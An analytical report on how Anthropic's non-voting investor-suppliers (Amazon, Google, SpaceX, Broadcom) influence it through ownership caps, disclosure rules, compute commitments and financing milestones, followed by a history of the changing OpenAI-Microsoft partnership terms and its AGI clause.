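Delaware law gives each class of shareholders a vote on charter changes that would harm its special rights, even if its shares normally carry no votes. Amazon and Google probably own most of Class N between them. If so, they could jointly block such a change, for example one that removed Class N's right to convert into Class A. They could not use this vote to remove a chief executive or delay a model.

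Anthropic also published an investors' rights agreement with its registration statement. Such agreements usually entitle large investors to certain financial information and to the company's help in selling shares publicly. A supplier that competes with the lab could value early information more than help with a sale.

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A supplier can therefore never cast the votes itself, but it can choose who receives them. Suppose that Class N makes up a third of the company and that Amazon sells its whole 14.7 percent stake to one buyer. Class A would grow from 66.7 to 81.4 percent of the company, and the buyer would own about 18 percent of Class A. The buyer would then have 9 percent of the general vote while Class F exists, and 18 percent afterwards. The suppliers' stakes could therefore give an outsider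 considerable influence, though not control of the board.

Amazon's power to sell its shares also puts pressure on Anthropic. If Amazon sold a large block, or if investors just expected it to, Anthropic's share price could fall. New funding would then cost Anthropic more, and employees paid partly in shares would lose money. But Amazon would also get less for the shares it sold, and any it kept would be worth less.

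An investor can also refuse to provide more money. In April 2026 Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, with $10 billion available immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Google doesn't need a vote to refuse anything beyond that. Such a refusal would probably have done more damage when Anthropic was smaller. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand even before its public offering.

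All these powers would exist in much the same form if the suppliers' shares carried votes.

### The ownership caps

Anthropic's agreements limit how much of the company its two largest investor-suppliers may own. The cap is 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Court documents had earlier put Google's limit at 15 percent.

In its latest purchase, Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Class N shares (135 million at an assumed price of $74 each) alongside the public offering. If that took Google over its ownership cap, the agreement allowed the companies to reduce the number of shares and put the rest of the money into a note, a form of loan.

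In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 shares, and an investor with a 14.99 percent cap owns 140 of them. The investor wants to buy 20 new shares, but that would give it 160 of 1,020, or 15.7 percent. It can buy only 11, which brings it to 151 of 1,011, or 14.9 percent, so it lends the company the price of the other nine. The company receives the same amount of money as if it had sold all 20 shares, but now owes part of it back. The cap therefore limits the investor's share of the company without limiting how much the company depends on the investor's money.

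#### How Amazon can exceed 12 percent

The form of Amazon's investment partly explains how a projected holding of 14.7 percent can fit with a 12 percent cap. At the end of September 2026, Amazon held $92.5 billion of non-voting preferred stock and $146.2 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Notes need not count toward a cap on shares until they convert.

Rough share counts support this explanation. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Amazon valued its preferred stock at about $56.40 per common share and its notes at about $79.44. That works out to 1.64 billion shares from the preferred stock and 1.84 billion from the notes. If the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares were about 5 percent of Anthropic, the company had around 17 billion shares in total. The preferred stock alone would then have been just under 10 percent, within the cap, and the notes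 took Amazon past it.

Converting all the notes would have given Amazon more than 17 percent, even after Anthropic sold new shares in the offering. The projected 14.7 percent would therefore fit a partial conversion, with the rest of the notes remaining as debt. But a 12 percent cap on all of Amazon's shares would have stopped the conversion sooner. Either Amazon had waived the cap, the cap did not cover all of these shares, or the contract measures ownership differently. For example, the contract might also count shares that Anthropic has promised to its staff. If those made the total 22 percent larger, 14.7 percent of the existing shares would be only 12 percent of that total.

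#### Whom the caps protect

Amazon and Google can each reportedly waive their own cap. If so, the caps do little to protect Anthropic from an investor that wants to own more. Anthropic can still refuse to sell new shares to that investor, but it could do that without a cap.

The caps make more sense as protection for the investors. In the United States, investors often ask for such limits so that a conversion or share buyback doesn't push them over a threshold that triggers new legal or accounting duties. Staying below 15 percent may also help an investor persuade competition authorities that it has no influence over the lab. Anthropic benefits too if the caps reassure regulators and customers, but the investors could end that reassurance at any time.

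A low cap on a supplier's stake could make the supplier less careful with the lab, because it would bear less of any loss it caused. A larger Class N stake would give the supplier more reason for restraint without giving it more control, since Class N shares carry no ordinary votes, however many the supplier holds.

### Relationships outside the related-party sections

US rules require a listed company to name anyone who owns more than 5 percent of any class of its voting shares, and to describe its larger transactions with them. Investors use these disclosures to check whether powerful shareholders are getting special deals. Class N shares do not count as voting shares for this purpose. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's largest relationships with suppliers that also invest in it therefore fall outside the prospectus sections on principal shareholders and related parties, even though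 Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company.

The same definition affects oversight inside Anthropic. Nasdaq requires a company's audit committee, or another independent group of directors, to review related-party transactions for conflicts of interest, but only if US disclosure rules cover them. Anthropic's directors may well examine a new contract with Amazon just as carefully, but Amazon's Class N stake does not oblige them to.

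Elsewhere, Anthropic describes its suppliers' stakes, its main purchase commitments and the conflicts of interest, and it has published financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. It had to publish these agreements because they were important to its business, so a smaller deal with a supplier that is also an investor could go unreported.

The suppliers' reports don't provide the missing information. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of the companies that supply, invest in or host Anthropic, and found 18 relationships. Both sides named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale. Google's parent Alphabet referred to Anthropic only as "a private company". The cloud company Akamai disclosed a contract worth about $11.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus did not mention by name.

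Anthropic valued the convertible notes Amazon held at $130.5 billion at the end of September, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. Some difference is normal because a borrower takes its own credit into account when valuing its debt, but neither company explained the size of this one.

Outsiders have little evidence of whether Amazon charges Anthropic more than it would charge a lab in which it had no stake. If Amazon and Google had held the same stakes in voting shares, Anthropic would have had to list both as principal shareholders and describe its larger dealings with each.

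## What Anthropic's compute and financing contracts require

Anthropic's suppliers cannot elect its directors, but its contracts require it to pay them for compute until as late as 2045, regardless of who sits on its board. Google and Amazon have also made part of their further investment dependent on Anthropic's growth.

Anthropic described its main supply contracts in its prospectus and updated several of the sums in November 2026. The table combines the terms that Zinner and Sean (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*) took from successive versions of the prospectus. SpaceXAI is the part of SpaceX that makes the Grok models and rents out data centres. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs.

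| Supplier | Sum | Period | Owed regardless of use? | Who may cancel, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes | Anthropic, if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes | Anthropic, if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
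| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Yes | Anthropic, for the same kind of breach, or block by block for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 into 2029 | Only until a cancellation takes effect | Either company, on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other |
| Google and others (TPUs) | About $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, price and how Anthropic deploys the chips | Some deployments go ahead only if certain conditions are met |

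The minimum commitments to Google and Amazon include a "true-up", a payment that makes up any shortfall. If Anthropic has spent only $100 billion with Google by July 2033, it owes the other $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic cannot end the contract on the grounds that demand has fallen or that it dislikes something Google has asked for. If it left Amazon halfway through, with $55 billion unspent, it would have to pay that sum as well as the price of replacement capacity.

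The long terms also give Anthropic some security, since a supplier that has promised years of service cannot simply sell the same chips to someone else. Late delivery is a more likely problem. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. Anthropic's right to cancel undelivered blocks may therefore be useful.

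Sean calculated that the three minimums, spread evenly over their terms, come to about $34 billion a year. The SpaceXAI contract is the easiest to end, but it will be Anthropic's largest yearly bill. SpaceXAI will charge about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it has delivered everything.

### Why the reported totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. They differ mainly in what they include.

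- The $475 billion total covers cloud services only. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI in the October prospectus. The rest is for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.
- The $517 billion total is The Information's count of the deals Anthropic made in 11 months. A draft prospectus gave nearly the same figure, at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.
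- The $750 billion total adds leased chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, broke down the version in the draft prospectus, which included more than $160 billion for TPUs through Broadcom and up to $150 billion for deals still under negotiation.
- The $895.4 billion total, from the amendment of November 2, covers all the purchase commitments and leases Anthropic had signed. About $213.8 billion of it is conditional or open to termination, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, pointed out. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its data centre.
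- The $900.9 billion total comes from a further amendment on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Some of the contracts also grew while journalists were reporting on them. The draft prospectus put SpaceX's maximum at $84.5 billion, according to 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*, and Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week. A minimum can also be well below what a customer expects to spend. In May, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic would pay Google $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not establish whether that figure covered the same agreements as the minimum in the prospectus.

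Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of these sums in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. The other half is due later, much of it for capacity that nobody has built yet.

### A supplier that can cancel

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then wrote on X that the company reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity (Fortune, 2026). The press release did not include this condition, and Euronews (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether the contract did. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

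Later that month Musk gave a commercial reason for wanting the chips back. He said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for a short lease and might need the capacity if compute became "super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". SpaceX told US regulators in June that it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

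Under the June terms, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, and either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October the companies had more than doubled the monthly sum and postponed the first possible notice to January 2027. Anthropic gained several months of security but came to rely on SpaceX for far more capacity. It agreed to the expansion after Musk had publicly reserved the right to withdraw. Its managers may have doubted that he would do it, or found no one else with that many chips ready.

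Once the initial periods end, SpaceX could give notice without relying on a clause about harm to humanity. It could do so because of something Anthropic had said in public, because it wanted the chips for Grok, or for no stated reason. Until then, it can withdraw over Anthropic's conduct only if the contract gives it that right. The design of Anthropic's share classes has no bearing on this power, because SpaceX is not among the cloud and chip companies that own Anthropic's shares.

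The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if data centres became scarcer, SpaceX could use the clause to cancel and offer a new contract at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

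Palihapitiya's numbers look too high for early 2027. Doubling the price would bring the bill to $6.2 billion a month, while Anthropic's total revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. Unless Anthropic grows much larger first, SpaceX would have to ask for less. A smaller increase seems more plausible, because Anthropic would have little time to replace hundreds of thousands of chips in 90 days.

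SpaceX would also risk much of its own revenue. One unnamed customer provided 34.5 percent of it in the third quarter, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX contract before any other, because it costs more per month and Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the chips back but he expected the opposite to happen, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

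The replacement capacity may come too late to help Anthropic in a dispute in early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments after September 2027. Some of the companies meant to build this capacity still have to borrow the money, and Anthropic warned investors that the capacity might arrive late, cost more or never arrive. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are more certain and will supply some additional capacity in 2027.

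### Money from the suppliers

#### Google and Amazon

Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement it signed in March 2026. Zinner found that the agreement also offers up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access to this money depends partly on Anthropic's agreements with other compute providers and partly on its revenue over the previous 12 months. Google can defer the money tied to revenue if Anthropic misses a target. The amount available also falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering, which it later agreed to do. Rijo puts the amount Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion, the figure from the April announcement, so published accounts differ on the size of the incentive.

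When Amazon and Anthropic extended their partnership in April, Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). By October, the additional amount was $15 billion, which Anthropic can draw in steps of $5 billion as it reaches capacity milestones in its contracts with Amazon.

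The milestones work like a rebate for a loyal customer, except that Amazon receives shares for its money. If Anthropic moved work to Google and so reached Amazon's next milestone a year late, it would wait a year longer for the next $5 billion. Amazon's investment can cover only a small part of the contract, although critics sometimes describe such deals as suppliers paying for their own sales. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), and Anthropic owes it a minimum of about six times that. Most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

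#### Set-off against old loans

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that a cap on Amazon's ownership has kept from turning into shares. When the loans mature, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements (a "set-off").

Amazon regularly owes Anthropic money, for instance from sales of Claude through its cloud. If Amazon owed $2 billion under an agreement that allows set-off, and $1.5 billion of its loans to Anthropic fell due, it could deduct that $1.5 billion and pay Anthropic only $500 million. Amazon would then recover its loans without waiting for Anthropic to pay, which would be especially valuable if Anthropic were in financial trouble and other creditors were waiting too.

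This gives Amazon little influence while Anthropic is doing well. If these are the loans behind the convertible notes that Amazon valued at $146.2 billion in September, the right to shares is worth more than 20 times the original debt. Amazon would prefer the shares to repayment unless Anthropic's value collapsed. In that case, set-off would reduce Anthropic's income from sales when it most needed cash.

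#### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom's notes for chip rent can total $42 billion, none of which Anthropic can draw as cash. Rijo found that a note normally carries 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues it during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt every three months and then accrues interest itself.

The table shows how a note for $1 billion of rent grows in its first year. At 9 percent, the quarterly rate is 2.25 percent, and at 13 percent it is 3.25 percent.

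| Time since issue | Debt at 9 percent | Debt at 13 percent |
|---|---|---|
| At issue | $1,000.0 million | $1,000.0 million |
| 3 months | $1,022.5 million | $1,032.5 million |
| 6 months | $1,045.5 million | $1,066.1 million |
| 9 months | $1,069.0 million | $1,100.7 million |
| 12 months | $1,093.1 million | $1,136.5 million |

Compounding adds about $3 million to the $90 million of simple interest in the first year, and it adds more each later year. After five years, the 9 percent note would grow to about $1.56 billion and the 13 percent note to about $1.90 billion. If Anthropic owed all $42 billion for a year, its debt would rise by $3.9 billion at 9 percent and $5.7 billion at 13 percent.

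The notes let Anthropic use chips before it has earned the money to pay for them. A lab that expects to be much larger in five years may find that worthwhile even at 9 percent interest. If Anthropic stopped growing, it would have to pay the deferred rent, plus interest, without any increase in income.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Most of Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. According to Kahn, about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. That is 15 percent of the $70.7 billion Anthropic must pay for compute and other commitments in the year to September 2027.

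Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion at a yearly rate, so growth has to cover much of the gap. Cape Fear Advisors projected revenue for the following four quarters, first with growth staying at the third quarter's rate of 47 percent a quarter, and then with the growth rate continuing to fall as steeply as it did between the second and third quarters. The table compares the payments due with both projections and with a case of no growth.

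| Revenue in the year to September 2027 | Payments due per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
| $67.8 billion (no growth) | $1.04 |
| $81.7 billion (growth keeps slowing sharply) | $0.87 |
| $193.6 billion (growth continues at 47 percent a quarter) | $0.37 |

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure. To keep the new payments at that share of revenue, it would need about $122 billion of revenue over the year, 80 percent more than it would earn at the third quarter's pace. The comparison is rough because Anthropic can record a cost in a different year from when the payment is due. But a lab with these commitments cannot stop growing for long without using up its savings or raising more money.

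### How the contracts reward growth

Suppose Anthropic is considering delaying a model by three months to run more safety tests, and expects to lose $3 billion in sales as a result. If compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue and Anthropic could hand back what it didn't use, it would save about $1.7 billion, so the delay would cost it about $1.3 billion. Under a minimum commitment, it would have to pay for the unused compute anyway, so the delay would cost the full $3 billion, more than twice as much.

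The delay could also cost Anthropic some of the milestone financing from Google or Amazon. The directors would know all this before they voted, even if neither company had heard of the plan.

Anthropic faces a similar problem when deciding whom to sell to. It estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who had violated its usage policy. Cutting off such customers costs Anthropic that revenue without reducing its minimum payments, though it can recover the loss if it sells the freed capacity to someone else. It probably could in a year when demand exceeded its supply of compute. If demand weakened, enforcing the policy would cost more.

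Only some of this pressure amounts to influence by the suppliers. A data centre owner with no interest in AI policy would also want a minimum commitment, so Anthropic would face the same fixed bills and the same reasons to grow. Google's revenue targets resemble conditions that an ordinary investor might set. Amazon's capacity milestones are different, because they reward Anthropic for using more of Amazon's own product, and SpaceX's right to cancel leaves Anthropic open to pressure from SpaceX in particular. The minimum commitments are much larger than either, but they reflect the cost of being a frontier lab more than any supplier's control over it.

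### Cash, costs and spare capacity

Anthropic now has enough money to ignore some of these incentives. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the proceeds of its public offering bring the total to about $250 billion. That would cover more than half of the payments due before the end of 2030, even without any revenue, and Anthropic can borrow another $14.8 billion. It could therefore pay its suppliers without the $20 billion that Google has offered, though the milestones could matter more if Anthropic spends its reserves before its revenue grows enough to cover its payments.

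Anthropic's compute costs have also fallen sharply relative to its revenue. They were about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55 percent of it a year later, according to Zinner. The share fell to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 percent in the third. Anthropic attributed that quarter's operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

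In the third quarter Anthropic paid extra for the flexibility of short-term compute, much as the theory of hold-up predicts. It expects to lower this cost by switching to long-term capacity, which would improve its profits but commit it to spending that it could not soon cancel.

Anthropic can also put spare capacity to other uses. Serving customers accounted for $2.4 billion of the roughly $9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, so most of its compute went to other work such as research and training. It could move chips to research if sales fell, or use them to serve more customers if it paused a training run. In November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, despite its fixed bills. Moving chips keeps them in use, but research brings in no money at first, so this helps less with a long fall in sales than with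 a short delay.

In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company plans its compute purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. Anthropic signed its current agreements with Google, Amazon and SpaceX after he said this. Outsiders don't have the forecast, so they cannot tell whether these agreements fit it.

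### What Anthropic has not disclosed

US rules let a company black out contract terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, capacity units and chip prices, as well as several of the prices at which loans convert into shares.

Without the targets, it is hard to estimate how strongly Google's financing rewards growth. Anthropic has told investors that it has exceeded such targets in the past. If the next target is half of Anthropic's current revenue, the company could delay a model for months without losing funding. If the target is close to Anthropic's own forecast, one bad quarter might let Google defer the money. Amazon's milestones also leave it unclear whether Anthropic would have to wait for its funding if Amazon itself delivered the capacity late.

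Anthropic published even less about the largest supply contracts. According to Rijo's list of the exhibits, it filed a lease for chips alongside the financing agreements, but not its cloud contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceXAI. The prospectus summarises the sums, dates and main cancellation rights in these contracts, but investors cannot check whether a supplier may favour its own models when chips are short, or whether any contract restricts what Anthropic does with the compute.

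SpaceX has not filed its agreements with Anthropic either. It told regulators that the agreements were ordinary business contracts and that its business did not substantially depend on them, partly because either side could cancel.

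## How the terms between OpenAI and Microsoft changed from 2019 to 2026

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts are private, and most are too new to have gone through a serious dispute. OpenAI and Microsoft have rewritten their 2019 partnership several times, usually announcing at least the main terms. Both companies wanted the partnership to look healthy, so their announcements leave gaps. Sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against them fills some of these. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial in May 2026.

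Microsoft has never had a vote on the board that controls OpenAI, although it had an observer there for some months after the board crisis of November 2023. Its influence has come mainly from contracts, so the partnership is useful evidence of what an investor that is also a supplier can do without a vote on the board.

### The terms at each date

The table lists the terms the companies announced. Azure is Microsoft's cloud, and an API is the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

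| Date | OpenAI's compute | Microsoft's licence | Sales through other clouds | Revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure only | Preferred partner for selling some "pre-AGI" technology | Not announced | Not announced |
| January 2023 | Azure only | Use of OpenAI's models across Microsoft's products | None | Not announced |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | Rights to OpenAI's technology through 2030 | API runs only on Azure | Both ways, through 2030 |
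| October 2025 | Any supplier, with another $250 billion promised to Azure | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032 | Non-API products, plus API access for US national security customers | Until a panel confirms AGI |
| April 2026 | Microsoft is the "primary" cloud partner | Non-exclusive, through 2032 | All products | From OpenAI only, through 2030, with a cap |

OpenAI made the 2019 deal to pay for compute. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product would also cover the cost but would change its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead. Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (Microsoft, 2019). Microsoft committed another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). By the end of 2025, it had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion total, according to Game Industry Library (2026).

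The exclusivity was broadest in 2023, when Microsoft (2023) announced that Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and in future one for every ten OpenAI employees. Microsoft could also take part in "major decisions" that affected how it sold the technology. Staff inside a lab can learn of its plans early, much as a board observer can.

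Microsoft wanted these rights partly because it depended on OpenAI too. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and was therefore "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software of its early personal computers, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company. The licence protected Microsoft's investment from hold-up, much as the exclusivity clause had protected Fisher Body's.

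In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity before buying it elsewhere (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also announced that it "has approved" OpenAI building additional capacity, mainly for research and training, which implies that OpenAI had needed Microsoft's permission to build its own data centres.

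The October 2025 agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's stake was then about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion. The agreement also let OpenAI develop some products with other companies and release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met certain capability criteria. If OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to release such models, the earlier contract had restricted how it released models as well as where it bought compute.

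Microsoft (2026) announced the latest amendment on April 27, 2026. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, but it must release them on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it described AGI as a system that could master a field as well as the world's experts, and master more fields than any one person. Its partnership with Microsoft covered only technology that fell short of AGI. Nadella confirmed in court that Microsoft's early agreements gave it no interest in what OpenAI developed after reaching AGI.

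The AGI clause let Microsoft profit from systems that preceded AGI while the nonprofit kept AGI. If OpenAI built a system that could do most scientific research, its board could decide whether and how to release it, and Microsoft would have no right to use it in its products. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI. After a declaration, or once the technology reached a set level of profit, Microsoft would keep access to existing models but risk losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

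No class of shares could have given OpenAI this power to end an investor's most valuable rights by its own decision. But the clause did not protect OpenAI's independence in the decisions it had to make before AGI, and it made a large sum of money depend on a scientific judgement. For example, if a lab owed its partner a hypothetical $8 billion a year for five more years and declaring AGI would cancel the payments, the board could save $40 billion by deciding that its latest model qualified. The partner would have an equally strong reason to deny it.

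The October 2025 agreement dealt with that problem by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. It also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Verified AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive licence, Azure's exclusivity over the API and the revenue share. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted through 2030. The agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others, but limited its computing power if it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared.

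This agreement removed most of the protection for OpenAI's mission, because the nonprofit could no longer keep Microsoft from using AGI when it arrived. The rights that would still lapse mainly affected the two companies' finances.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later, they made the revenue share independent of OpenAI's technological progress and ended the exclusivity that would have lapsed with AGI. Their announcement listed "greater predictability" as a benefit and did not mention AGI. It left open whether the panel still has a role in ending Microsoft's access to research methods.

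The stated reason is believable because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would find it hard to value a company whose main partnership could change after a disputed declaration. Microsoft exchanged payments that might stop early for payments that continue through 2030. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also lost interest in such clauses. When OpenAI announced Amazon's investment in February, he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", according to GeekWire.

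### Where Microsoft's rights limited OpenAI

#### Consent to the restructuring

OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic has. OpenAI and Microsoft signed a non-binding memorandum in September (OpenAI, 2025), and in October they stated that Microsoft "supports" the restructuring. According to Fortune (2025), their October agreement removed a limit that the 2019 partnership had placed on OpenAI's ability to raise capital. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said the company made several changes after nearly a year of talks with them.

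The accounts of how Microsoft used its position come from anonymous sources. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the negotiations over OpenAI's restructuring had become very difficult. According to ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*, the companies disagreed over Microsoft's stake in the new company and its control over OpenAI's compute and products. OpenAI had more to lose from a delay because half of a planned $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the restructuring.

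Neither company has published the clause that gave Microsoft a say, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could have blocked the plan. But Microsoft gave its support in the same agreement that extended its licence past AGI and removed the cap on its returns. The simplest explanation is that Microsoft traded its consent for those terms. A contractual right to consent probably gave Microsoft as much bargaining power over this decision as a large block of votes would have.

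#### The failed purchase of Windsurf

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI tools for programmers, for a reported $3 billion. Windsurf promised not to negotiate with anyone else for a set period. In July an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that this period had expired, according to Garfinkle's *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (2025). Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, co-founder and some staff, and licensed its technology. Google paid about $2.4 billion, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025).

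Microsoft's part in the failure is less certain. Its licence to OpenAI's technology might have extended to anything OpenAI acquired, and it sells a competing programming tool, GitHub Copilot. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* attributes the collapse partly to the access Microsoft would have gained to Windsurf's intellectual property. Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft* reports that The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources described a dispute over this in June.

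The June report makes the explanation more credible because it came out before the deal failed. But OpenAI has confirmed only that the period expired, and Windsurf's founders may simply have preferred Google's offer. If the licence was the obstacle, it could have deterred OpenAI without any objection from Microsoft, because OpenAI would have been paying $3 billion for technology that a competitor could also use. The October agreement excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights, but the companies announced no similar exception for start-ups that OpenAI buys.

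#### Amazon's investment

Amazon and OpenAI signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023 but did not form a partnership until February 2026. GeekWire points out that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had been an obstacle until October 2025, because it gave Microsoft the right of first refusal on compute and prevented OpenAI from developing products jointly with others.

Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due in March 2026 and $35 billion later. According to OpenAI (2026), the company added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud and promised to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon became the only outside cloud company that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing teams of AI agents. The companies also planned a "stateful" service on Amazon's cloud, which would remember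 earlier work.

The word "stateful" mattered because of Microsoft's contract. In a stateless exchange, a customer's software sends a request, the model answers and the connection ends. On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly said that such requests would still run only on Azure, even when they came from a product OpenAI had built with Amazon. They added that the contract had "always contemplated" such partnerships, and that Azure would continue to host Frontier itself. The boundary between stateful and stateless is hard to draw in practice, since an agent with a memory still has to send requests to a model, and each of those might count as stateless.

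In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon over their $50 billion cloud deal. Microsoft executives thought the deal would violate "the spirit, if not the letter" of the contract, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026). An anonymous source close to Microsoft said it would go to court if OpenAI and Amazon broke the contract. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. In public, Microsoft pointed to the joint statement about stateless APIs (Carey, *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*, 2026).

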